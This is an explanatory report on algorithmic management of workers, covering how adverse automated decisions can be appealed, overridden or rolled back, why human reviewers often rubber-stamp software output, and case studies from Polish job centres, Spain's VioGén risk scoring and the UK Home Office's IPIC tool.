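# Keeping decisions reversible when AI systems manage organizations

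## What makes a management decision reversible?

Algorithmic management is the use of software, including AI, to do all or part of a manager's work, such as assigning, monitoring, evaluating or sanctioning workers. It developed on digital labour platforms, the apps through which drivers, couriers and freelancers find jobs, and employers now also use it in warehouses, shops, banks and call centres. Much of its output is routine, but some decisions are adverse, meaning that they take something from a person or refuse them something, such as a rejection, a dismissal, a debt notice or a cut in hours. Whether anyone can still undo an adverse decision depends on who is allowed to try, how soon they act, and what has happened in the meantime.

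*Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021) traces its title term to a 2015 study of ride-hail drivers by Lee and colleagues. It sorts what the software does into direction (what to do, in what order, by when), evaluation, and discipline, which includes rewards as well as punishments. Drivers in the 2015 study had 15 seconds to accept or refuse a trip. In Britain, an author who drove for Uber reported that drivers had to accept 80% of the trips the app gave them, and that the app logged them out for ten minutes if they declined one, a penalty that ends before anyone could read a complaint about it.

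Algorithmic management does not require AI. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* defines it as the use of computer-programmed procedures to coordinate labour, whether or not they use AI, and *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) also treats AI as optional. A fixed rule in a ten-year-old rota program can cut someone's hours as effectively as a language model can.

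### Appeal, override and rollback

An appeal starts with the affected person, who asks for a second examination of a decision already made. If it succeeds, it changes that one decision. It depends on the person knowing that there was a decision, knowing where to complain, and thinking the complaint worth the trouble. Milanez and colleagues advise firms to tell workers how to seek "explanation, review and redress", a recommendation that TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* welcomes but considers too weak. (TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.)

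Someone inside the organization starts an override, often before the decision reaches the people it affects. For example, a rota program might give the Sunday shift to a worker whose child is in hospital, and the supervisor might move the shift before publishing the rota, so the worker may never hear about it. Wood cites a study of the food-delivery platforms Deliveroo and Foodora in Germany, where human dispatchers watched riders and orders in real time and stepped in when something went wrong.

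Whether a dispatcher or supervisor can override a decision depends on the system. *Algorithmic Management*, a later article with the same title as Wood's paper, summarizes his scale. Under "conditional" algorithmic management, the system calls on human managers to intervene; under "high", it runs without needing them, though they can still override it; under "full", they cannot intervene at all. Full algorithmic management is probably rare. *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías, Rani and colleagues, 2022) concluded that full automation of management is impossible in regular workplaces. So in most firms somebody could step in, though their review may be nominal, with little chance of changing the outcome.

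A rollback returns a system, or a whole batch of decisions, to an earlier state. The people who run the system start the rollback after something has gone wrong, without waiting for an affected person to complain. Engineers routinely do this with software by reinstalling the previous version after a faulty update. When the software makes management decisions, reinstalling the previous version stops new errors but doesn't undo the decisions already carried out. If the faulty version sent out 400 dismissal letters, somebody still has to find each recipient and withdraw each letter.

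### One case, one rule, or the software itself

Suppose a retailer's scheduling program counts approved medical leave as absence and gives fewer hours to staff with many absences. Three hundred people lose hours. One of them appeals, and her manager restores her hours. This reverses the decision for her, but the rule remains, so next month the program will cut her hours again along with the others'.

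The retailer can instead correct the rule. This protects all 300 workers from then on, but it doesn't restore any pay they lost because of last month's rota. To do that, the retailer also has to find and reopen every case the rule affected. If it stored only the finished rotas, without the absence counts behind them, it may be unable to identify those cases.

The retailer's reliance on the program can also make the decision hard to reverse. If its managers decide to stop using software to set hours, they may find that nobody still at the company knows how to staff 40 shops by hand. The scheduling software can also be hard to identify and switch off. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution asking for new EU rules, notes that algorithmic management is often an integral part of legacy software rather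 than a separate program. If the scheduling rule is part of the system that also runs payroll, the firm cannot turn that system off without stopping payroll too.

A firm may be able to reverse decisions at one of these levels but not at another. For example, a platform with a generous appeals desk may have no way to find the other victims of a faulty fraud rule. Another company's engineers may be able to restore last week's model within minutes, even though nobody there answers a dismissed worker's email. Reform proposals also address different levels. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, call for a right to independent human review, which helps in a single case, and a duty to suspend harmful systems, which stops a bad rule from producing more cases. They also want employers to stay responsible for software they buy from vendors. Otherwise,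 an employer could answer a complaint by pointing to a rule that only the vendor can change.

### Cancelling a decision and restoring a person

Cancelling a decision means withdrawing it so that it no longer applies. Restoration means putting the person affected in the position they would have been in without the decision, which can require much more.

Marta, an invented driver, earns €650 a week through a ride-hail platform. The platform's software flags two of her trips as fraudulent and blocks her account, which platforms call deactivation. She appeals the same day. In the third week she misses a car payment, and in the fifth the lender repossesses the car and sells it at auction. Her private-hire licence also comes up for renewal during this time. She cannot pay the fee, so the licence lapses, and the city, which caps the number of licences, gives her place to the next person on the waiting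 list. After six weeks a reviewer finds that a GPS fault made the two trips look fraudulent and reinstates her.

The platform can restore Marta's account at once, with her rating and trip history if it kept them. It could also pay her for six weeks of lost income at €650 a week, which is €3,900, less the fuel she did not buy and plus the late fees she ran up. Such a payment is a compensating action, a new act that offsets an earlier one that can't be erased. But a stranger bought her car in good faith, and her licence now belongs to another driver. She could put the €3,900 towards another car, though on worse terms because she now has a default on her credit file. The platform can't pay to reopen the city's waiting list for licences, so she has no lawful way to use her account when it is restored.

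The platform counts her appeal as a success in its statistics. It has cancelled the decision completely, but has restored perhaps half of what she lost, or much less if it pays her nothing.

The platform could have avoided nearly all of this by leaving the account open until the reviewer had looked at the trips. Lawyers call this suspensive effect, meaning that a decision does not take effect while an appeal is pending. The drawback is that some flagged drivers really are defrauding passengers, and they would also keep driving for six weeks. How worthwhile the rule is depends on how often the flags are wrong, how much harm a guilty driver can do during the wait, and how long the wait is. If the platform answered appeals in two days, delaying the block would allow little extra fraud, and blocking accounts immediately would also do much less damage to innocent drivers.

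### Why delay makes reversal harder

Most of Marta's losses came from the actions of people who had no part in the platform's decision. The lender and the licensing office each responded properly to a missed payment. Reversal gets harder with time mainly because others act on a decision, and the organization that made it cannot undo what they did. Undoing the block on the first day meant changing one field in a database, but by the sixth week it would have required the agreement of the lender, an auction buyer and the city.

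Records also disappear. Companies delete location data and message logs on a schedule and replace old models with new versions, so after a year a reviewer may be unable to rerun the calculation that produced a score. Supervisors leave or forget the details. Missing evidence usually hurts the person appealing, because the decision stands unless someone shows it was wrong.

A decision also becomes harder to reverse once the organization has filled the gap it left. If a firm has already replaced a worker it dismissed, reinstatement means employing two people for one post or dismissing the replacement, who did nothing wrong. A reversal in the first week would have corrected an injustice with little harm to anyone, but three months later it may create a second one, and a manager who would have conceded the mistake early on now has a decent reason to resist.

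Time does make a faulty rule easier to detect. A single odd rejection looks like bad luck, and the fault often becomes visible only after the rule has produced dozens of similar cases that someone can compare. But the individual needs a fast review, and firms tend to discover a broken rule late, when the early decisions are already hard to reverse. Good records ease this conflict somewhat, because a firm that finds the fault in month six can at least identify the people it harmed in month one.

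Management decisions vary widely in how quickly they become difficult to reverse. A supervisor can easily swap two names on a shift assignment until the shift begins. Afterwards, the firm can compensate a worker for the inconvenience but cannot give back the time. A price is even easier to change for future sales, since a shop can correct it in seconds. For past sales, the shop can refund customers who overpaid if it knows who they are, but it cannot identify the people who saw the price and left without buying.

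A rejected job applicant is in a worse position than either, even though the decision took away nothing she already had. She lost a chance at the job, one in twenty if there were twenty equally good candidates, and reopening her file after the employer has filled the post does not bring that chance back. The employer can offer to consider her for the next vacancy or pay her something for the lost opportunity. She also has the least information about the decision. She may not know that software screened her application, she has no colleagues inside the firm to ask, and the employer may have deleted her file.

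Of these four decisions, dismissal is the easiest for a person to challenge and among the hardest to put right. There is a contract, a personnel file, a date and usually a stated reason, so the worker knows what to contest, and the employer can in principle cancel the decision and offer the job back. But far more depends on the decision, including income, housing and sometimes the right to stay in a country, and the worker starts to lose much of this within a month or two.

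### How common the software is

The broadest evidence comes from an OECD survey of 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, and that mid-level managers answered for workplaces of 20 or more people. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from allocating schedules to penalizing poor performance. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* counts a firm as an adopter of algorithmic management if it uses software for even one of these purposes.

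| Share of firms using software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| do any of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| evaluate workers in any way | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The bottom row matters most for reversibility, because a sanction is by definition an adverse decision. Its country figures come from Stan. The OECD's brief gives only an average for the six countries, 14%, which matches Stan's figures if each country counts equally: (67 + 4 × 4 + 1) / 6 = 14. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the transatlantic gap to regulation. The brief's explanation is more tentative and also includes the attitudes of firms and workers, and social dialogue (talks between employers and unions). One survey of six countries can hardly separate these causes.

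The American answers are also uniform. More than three-quarters of US managers said that their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few named fewer than eight. This may well be because firms buy such tools in bundles. Some managers may also have carelessly said yes to every tool. That would make the true gap smaller than 67 against 4, but it would take a great many careless answers to close it.

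All of these figures come from managers reporting on their own firms and on tools they benefit from, and 60% said the software had improved their decisions. Still, nearly two-thirds of those using the tools had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% were concerned that they could not follow the software's logic. Both concerns directly affect reversal, because overriding a decision requires someone with the authority to do so and some idea of what went wrong.

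Workers report less of this software than managers do. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which draws on a 2024 survey of working conditions across the EU, found that 19% of employees say a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their hours. These answers are compatible with the managers' answers because a firm that runs a rota program for one department counts as an adopter, even though most of its staff may never encounter the program. Workers may also not notice software that runs in the background. Differences in definition account for the rest of the gap. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), compared several surveys and found estimates as far apart as 42.3% of workers and 14.5% of firms, which it links to differences in wording and in whom or what each survey counts.

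The newest figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey, published on 14 October 2026. Of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed, 42% said they use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to, according to EUbusiness's *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). The 42% includes companies that have only a customer-service chatbot. The survey puts performance monitoring at 36% and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30%. EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives both figures as shares of the companies already using such tools. The Brussels Times must be right, because 47% named customer service, which is more than the 42% that use the tools at all. About 15% of all the surveyed companies therefore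 monitor performance with software, and about 13% use it for logistics, planning and scheduling.

Of the companies, 49% said they do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. 90% said people make these decisions, and they put the share of fully automated decisions at 2%. A manager who rewrites half the rota every week would give the same answers as one who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day.

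## Why do human reviewers approve what the software decides?

A reviewer who approves almost everything may be doing the job well, because if the software is usually right, most of its decisions deserve approval. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. Review is nominal when the reviewer would have approved the decision even if it had been wrong. This happens for five main reasons: reviewers have too little time, they see no evidence beyond the software's own, they lack the authority to change the outcome, they suffer personally for disagreeing, or they trust the machine too readily (automation bias). Only automation bias is a failing in the reviewer's own judgement. The other four would lead even a sceptical, well-trained person to approve wrong decisions, so employers can't fix them by training reviewers.

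### Too little time

Suppose a platform's fraud software flags 2,000 driver accounts a day, and three reviewers each have six hours a day to check them. Together they have 3 × 6 × 60 = 1,080 minutes, or about 32 seconds per case. A proper review takes 12 minutes, which includes reading the trip records, checking the driver's history and perhaps phoning the driver. At that pace they can finish 90 cases a day, or 4.5% of the total. Reviewing all 2,000 properly would take 400 hours a day, or 67 reviewers.

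The platform could hold every case until someone has examined it, but the queue would grow by 1,910 cases a day. It could examine 90 a day and let the rest through unread. Or it could have reviewers decide all 2,000 at 32 seconds each. Only the last option lets it tell drivers and regulators that a human reviews every case.

At 32 seconds per case, a reviewer who examines one file for 12 minutes uses up the time for 22 files. If her manager counts closed cases, being careful puts her behind, and she falls further behind if an override needs a written reason while an approval needs one click. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, had targets of this kind. The EU data-protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that these targets put the volume of notices above their accuracy, and that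 many employees processed the notices without proper review.

Some real reviewers have less than 32 seconds. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He thinks guards are very unlikely to get much longer to assess an algorithm's output. Short reviews aren't always bad. The European Union paper points out that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking a rule. Most adverse decisions about workers take longer to review because the reviewer has to find out what happened.

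### Evidence, authority and the cost of disagreeing

More time helps only if the reviewer has evidence that the software did not use. If a GPS fault makes honest trips look fraudulent, and the screen shows only the GPS trace and a fraud score calculated from it, the reviewer will reach the same conclusion in 12 minutes as in 32 seconds. The reviewer also needs evidence such as the passenger's account of the trip. California recently passed a law on this. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that draws on law firms' analyses, employers who rely primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone will need a reviewer to corroborate its output with other material, such as personnel records or witness interviews.

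Vendors often offer an explanation of the score instead. An explanation can show the reviewer which inputs mattered and may expose an absurd one. But it comes from the same system as the score, and it can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The European Union paper describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research that the paper cites suggests that simple explanations of difficult tasks can reduce overreliance.

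Language models probably make this problem worse, since they can write a polished justification for any recommendation. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for such models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) stress that an answer's fluency does not reliably indicate whether evidence supports it. A reviewer who reads a model's paragraph on why a worker deserves a warning may therefore have no more to check than she had without it.

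Some reviewers have good evidence but can't act on it. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Managers can also keep reviewers from using their formal authority. In Poland, employment advisers had the right to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

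Reviewers may also approve a decision because, as the European Union paper notes, they fear the consequences of disagreeing if the software later turns out to have been right. Approving is less risky for them. If a recruiter hires an applicant the software rejected and he performs badly, everyone can see the mistake and who made it. If she approves the rejection of someone who would have been excellent, he goes to work elsewhere and nobody at the firm learns of the mistake. A recruiter who worries about her record therefore has a reason to approve even when she thinks the software is probably wrong.

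Loyalty to their employer also pushes reviewers toward approval. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews and workshops with 13 hiring and banking professionals. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. We can't tell from 13 volunteers how common this attitude is, but it's hardly surprising in an employee.

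### What an organization gains from a nominal reviewer

Wagner calls this arrangement quasi-automation, the inclusion of humans as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated system. Lawmakers have written special rules for purely automated decisions, but in his account those rules stop applying once a person takes part, even if the person only rubber-stamps the result. An organization could then avoid the rules by hiring three reviewers and giving them 32 seconds per case.

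One of Wagner's examples also shows that an organization may want its staff to follow the software. Police officers who receive an algorithm's lead about an airline passenger can in theory ignore it. Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to do so, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate the system and lose a data point when an officer skips one.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and argued that a person with limited control over such a system may be held responsible for its failure. The term "moral crumple zone" compares that person to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. A nominal reviewer can therefore help an organization both by keeping a decision outside the rules on automation and by taking the blame if it turns out badly.

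Blaming the reviewer also makes further errors harder to reverse. If the platform disciplines the employee who approved a wrongful block, it can close the incident without asking why the software flagged the driver. The faulty rule then keeps flagging other drivers.

The threat of blame may make reviewers more careful where mistakes come to light quickly, as in a plane crash. But most wrongful rejections never come to light, and a reviewer with 32 seconds and no independent evidence has few ways to be careful.

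### What happens in experiments

Laboratory experiments can isolate automation bias fairly well, because participants have full authority to disagree with the software and nobody punishes them for it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform for *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study presented in October 2025. Participants didn't need hiring experience. In each of four rounds, they had four minutes to pick three of five job applicants for interview. Two applicants were white men and two were men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the researchers had made these four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention.

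Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other rounds they saw recommendations written to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the rates at which real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. Since there were three places, anyone who passed over the unqualified applicant had to give two places to one group, and the study recorded which group got them. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, were as follows.

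| Type of recommendation | Recommendations favouring white applicants | Participants favouring white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the software's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only a little when it was severe. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs when the software was severely biased against those applicants. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference, although that part of the analysis was exploratory.

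The experiment's main limitation is that the four serious applicants were equally good. People who followed the recommendation didn't choose a worse applicant, so using it to break the tie was a reasonable way to save effort. We therefore can't tell whether the same people would have approved a clearly bad choice. The experiment does show how a biased system can shape who gets an interview in close cases, which are common in hiring.

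The study also tested a remedy, an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and traits. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants took the test beforehand. The paper supports only a trend, since none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, so I would not advise an employer to rely on the test.

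Professionals with money at stake behaved quite differently in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, so some choices were better than others, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

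Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They also followed the two AIs equally, although the researchers had told them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The generic AI's grades still had an effect. Professionals who saw them discriminated against women, while those working alone favoured women.

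Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. Readers of the short summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), could easily miss the aversion, because the summary reports that people were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one but omits how seldom they followed either.

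Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 90% and 55%. The Washington participants had no strong reason to prefer any of the four serious applicants, so the recommendation could decide their choice. The European professionals compared people who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and had opinions about which of these mattered. A useful reviewer disagrees mainly when the software is wrong, but these professionals disagreed so indiscriminately that they earned no more with the AI than without it.

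Software can also mislead experts on questions that have a clear right answer. The European Union paper describes an experiment, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This makes it hard to dismiss the Washington result as merely amateurs using the software to break ties.

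Green and Chen showed in 2019 that giving people algorithmic risk assessments can change their decisions and sometimes make them worse or less fair, according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). The 2026 work is more conceptual than experimental. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers often invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority, and that they have argued for most safeguards rather than measured them.

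### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

One proposed remedy is to hide the software's output until the reviewer has recorded her own view. She then has to form an opinion from the file, and the record shows if she later changes her mind. The European Union paper recommends that auditors consider this approach. It gives the example of radiology, where some clinics encourage doctors to make an initial judgement before they see the AI's, and says that the delay can help reduce automation bias. It gives no figures for the reduction or for the drawbacks of the delay.

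The experiments provide some indirect support. The Washington participants treated the groups about equally when they saw no recommendation, so judgements recorded before they saw one would have been much less skewed, but it is unknown whether people would have stuck to those judgements after seeing the software's choice. The European professionals had to state which characteristics they valued before they saw any applicants, and they later resisted the AI's advice. That fits the idea that prior commitment strengthens independence, but every participant took this step, so the experiment can't show that it caused the resistance.

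The main drawback is time. If an independent judgement takes 12 minutes and comparing it with the software's output takes one more, the platform's three reviewers can handle only 83 of the 2,000 cases a day. Doing this for 30 random cases instead would take 390 minutes and leave 21 seconds, rather than 32, for each of the others. If the reviewers disagree with the software in 15% of the cases they judge blind but override only 1% of the rest, most of their disagreement is being lost in the normal process. The extra time would explain part of the gap, so the comparison can't isolate automation bias, but it would show that the normal review is weak. The platform could also test the review by planting known errors among the cases.

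Hiding the software's output is also difficult. If reviewers see only accounts that the software has flagged, they know what it decided before they open the file. The platform would have to mix in unflagged accounts, which adds to the workload. Where the software is better than the reviewer, as it was for most of the European professionals, recording her opinion first may make her more attached to her own mistake. The method seems best suited to serious, infrequent decisions that can wait an hour, such as dismissals. It does not help a reviewer who has no independent evidence or no power to act on what she finds.

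### Approving each case or supervising the system

Each of these reviewers must approve a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux distinguish this role from that of a supervisor, who watches a system that runs without her and steps in when necessary. They compare the approver to a gate and the supervisor to a switch. The difference is what happens if the person does nothing. A manager is a gate if a dismissal cannot proceed without her signature, however routinely she signs, and a switch if it goes ahead unless she vetoes it within an hour.

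An approval gate can be less safe than supervision, because a mandatory approver has to keep up with the volume of cases and sees them one at a time, while a supervisor can choose which cases to examine. Suppose 100 of the platform's 2,000 daily flags are wrong, and 80 of these come from a single GPS fault. Three approvers spending 32 seconds per case will each see about 27 of the GPS cases, scattered among more than 600 others, and may well approve them all. If the same three people instead examine 90 random cases properly, they can expect to find three or four with the same fault, which is enough to make them suspicious. They can then suspend the rule and search for the remaining cases, which an approver usually has no power to do.

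The supervisor also has some distance from the work. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must act for the process to function becomes part of its operation, which can weaken the critical distance that oversight requires. They therefore reserve "human overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and is in a position to intervene, which excludes someone who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgement.

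Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. A supervisor has to stay alert while the system runs normally, perhaps for weeks, and still know enough about individual cases to recognize a bad one. She can also gradually lose her independent judgment. If she has learned what fraud looks like mainly from the software's flags, she may miss the same kinds of fraud that it misses.

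Timing limits what a reviewer can reverse. She can stop a decision if she checks it before it takes effect, but by the time she reads last week's log, the drivers it lists as blocked have already lost a week's income. Baum and Laux also describe supervision in advance, in which people set limits on what the system may do. For example, a platform could decide not to allow its software to block any account permanently.

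Requiring approval still has one advantage over supervision, because inaction protects the worker. If the manager who must sign a dismissal is ill or overwhelmed, the employee keeps the job for another day, whereas an inattentive supervisor lets the dismissal through. An organization can use both roles, assigning the few decisions that would be hardest to undo to an approver with enough time to review them, and the rest to a supervisor. Baum and Laux advise against giving one person both roles where that is avoidable. Where it isn't, they suggest that someone independent of the front line review the overall pattern of decisions, including those the approver signed.

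## When officials may overrule the software, do they?

Staff could formally overrule the software used at job centres in Poland, police stations in Spain, the UK's immigration department and a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. In Poland and Spain they seldom did. Hotline staff did so often, and more often when the software was wrong. The information staff could see and the burden of disagreeing probably explain much of the difference. The quality of the software also matters, and an override rate doesn't measure it.

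### Poland: 24 questions and three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to place unemployed people in one of three "profiles of assistance". A clerk interviewed the person, software turned the answers into points, and the total determined the profile. The labour ministry kept the scoring secret until a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won a court case for its release. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) describes the scoring as a simple sum of the points for 24 answers, each worth between 0 and 8. Eight answers came from the person's registration record, and the clerk entered the other 16. More points supposedly meant that the person was less employable. The maximum was 155 points. Anyone with more than 22 went into profile II, and anyone with more than 59 went into profile III.

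A woman who registered mainly to get health insurance would have scored 4 points for that reason, 4 for saying she would not have registered if she already had insurance, and 7 for expecting the job centre to find her work. The software also gave every woman one point, so she would have had 16 before it counted her age, schooling or health. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that 41% of people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave health insurance as their main reason.

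People in profile II had the widest choice of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidized jobs. People in profile I mainly got job placement, because they were expected to find work anyway. People in profile III could use none of the regular programmes, only outsourced services and special programmes that job centres rarely offered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Some of them wanted to be in profile III because it freed them from job-search duties while they kept their health insurance. According to Flaszyńska, after the questionnaire began to circulate online, some people deliberately gave the answers that would put them there.

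Clerks could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry data cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, and only about half of them had ever done so. The 0.58% figure seems to describe the start of the scheme. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), report that clerks accepted 99.4% of profiles in the first half-year and that almost a third of job centres changed none. They think changes probably became more common later, though the share of profiles changed stayed below 4%.

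To change a profile, a clerk had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The system also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change. Accepting the result required no justification and triggered no warning. In 2014 each clerk had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question she had to fill in. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a researcher for a group that monitors automated decisions, also mentions that clerks feared their supervisors' reaction if someone later questioned a change.

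The ministry's training material may have further narrowed the use of overrides. It told clerks they could change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. This advice treats the override mainly as a defence against lying, and much less as a way to correct bad scoring.

Many clerks nevertheless said they changed results that seemed wrong to them. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one employee in each of 190 job centres, and 58% said they always or mostly did this, while 33% said they never did or mostly didn't. If these answers and the ministry's counts are both right, clerks either seldom thought a result was wrong or prevented wrong results before the software produced them.

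Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that some staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. They could do this because the questionnaire left them discretion in choosing answers. It listed 22 reasons why a person might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not among them, so clerks had to pick something else, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". A clerk who picks an answer to produce a particular profile has in effect overruled the software, but she will appear in the statistics as having accepted its result.

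The unemployed had much less power to change the result. They could not see which answers the clerk ticked, some never learned their profile, and the law gave them no appeal. The Polish Ombudsman challenged the lack of an appeal before the Constitutional Tribunal in the *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (2016). The Tribunal ruled against the scheme in June 2018, but for a different reason, because parliament, not the minister, had to define which personal data the tool could use. The state audit office had doubts about the scheme's fairness and effectiveness, and in a 2016 ministry survey 80% of job centres said the rules needed to change.

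Parliament abolished profiling from June 2019, and job centres could then offer any form of help to anyone. The ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and did not change the formula for its two underlying scales.

### Spain: a score that decides on protection

Spain launched VioGén in 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer enters the answers to 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon, and the software returns a risk level from none to extreme. Police protection depends on that level.

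The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. The VioGén software rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home, where her husband later killed her.

From 2018 onwards, Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, offered the Spanish interior ministry a free confidential audit. The ministry never accepted, so Eticas examined the system from outside, partly by interviewing women who had gone through it. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, although it is formally a recommendation. According to the audit findings in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, officers raise the risk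 in 5% of cases. These figures leave almost no cases in which an officer lowered it, so nearly all overrides give women more protection. Only 35% of the women interviewed knew their score, so most could hardly ask the police to reconsider it.

The 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how good the scores are. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* calls the system's measured performance reasonable and says hardly anyone thinks women would be safer without it. It also reports that some officers rely on the result blindly, and that a series of "low risk" cases ended in the killing of a woman or her children. These deaths alone do not show that the scoring is bad, because VioGén had processed 600,000 cases by January 2020, and even a very good system would rate some women who are later attacked as low risk.

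The audit also found that officers raised the risk rating less often when they felt overworked. The software presumably makes just as many mistakes on a busy day, so officers with more time would probably have raised some of the ratings that were left unchanged. The evidence is limited, since the auditors call their sample of victims and lawyers unrepresentative.

The audit findings also include a warning that if officers have no clear instructions on when to intervene, two women in similar danger may receive different scores because different officers took their reports. Encouraging officers to override scores more often would not fix this inconsistency.

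The Spanish government has since announced significant updates to the programme, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025). A more accurate score would leave officers with fewer errors to catch, but they would still need time and guidance to catch those that remain.

### The Home Office: rejecting takes more work

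The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to migrants' records and recommends the next enforcement action to consider. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group that studied documents disclosed about the tool, reports that an official must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

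The difference in time limits has received less attention than the explanations, but it directly affects whether decisions can be reversed. Officials have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. Once the shorter period ends, an official who regrets accepting a recommendation can no longer change her answer in the tool, while a colleague who rejected one can still accept it. If either answer gets a longer period, one would expect it to be acceptance, since accepting moves a person closer to enforcement.

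According to a decision notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office says that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that IPIC is "not an automated decision-making tool". Privacy International could still be right even if all of this is true, because its concern is that backlogs and casework targets make the quicker answer attractive.

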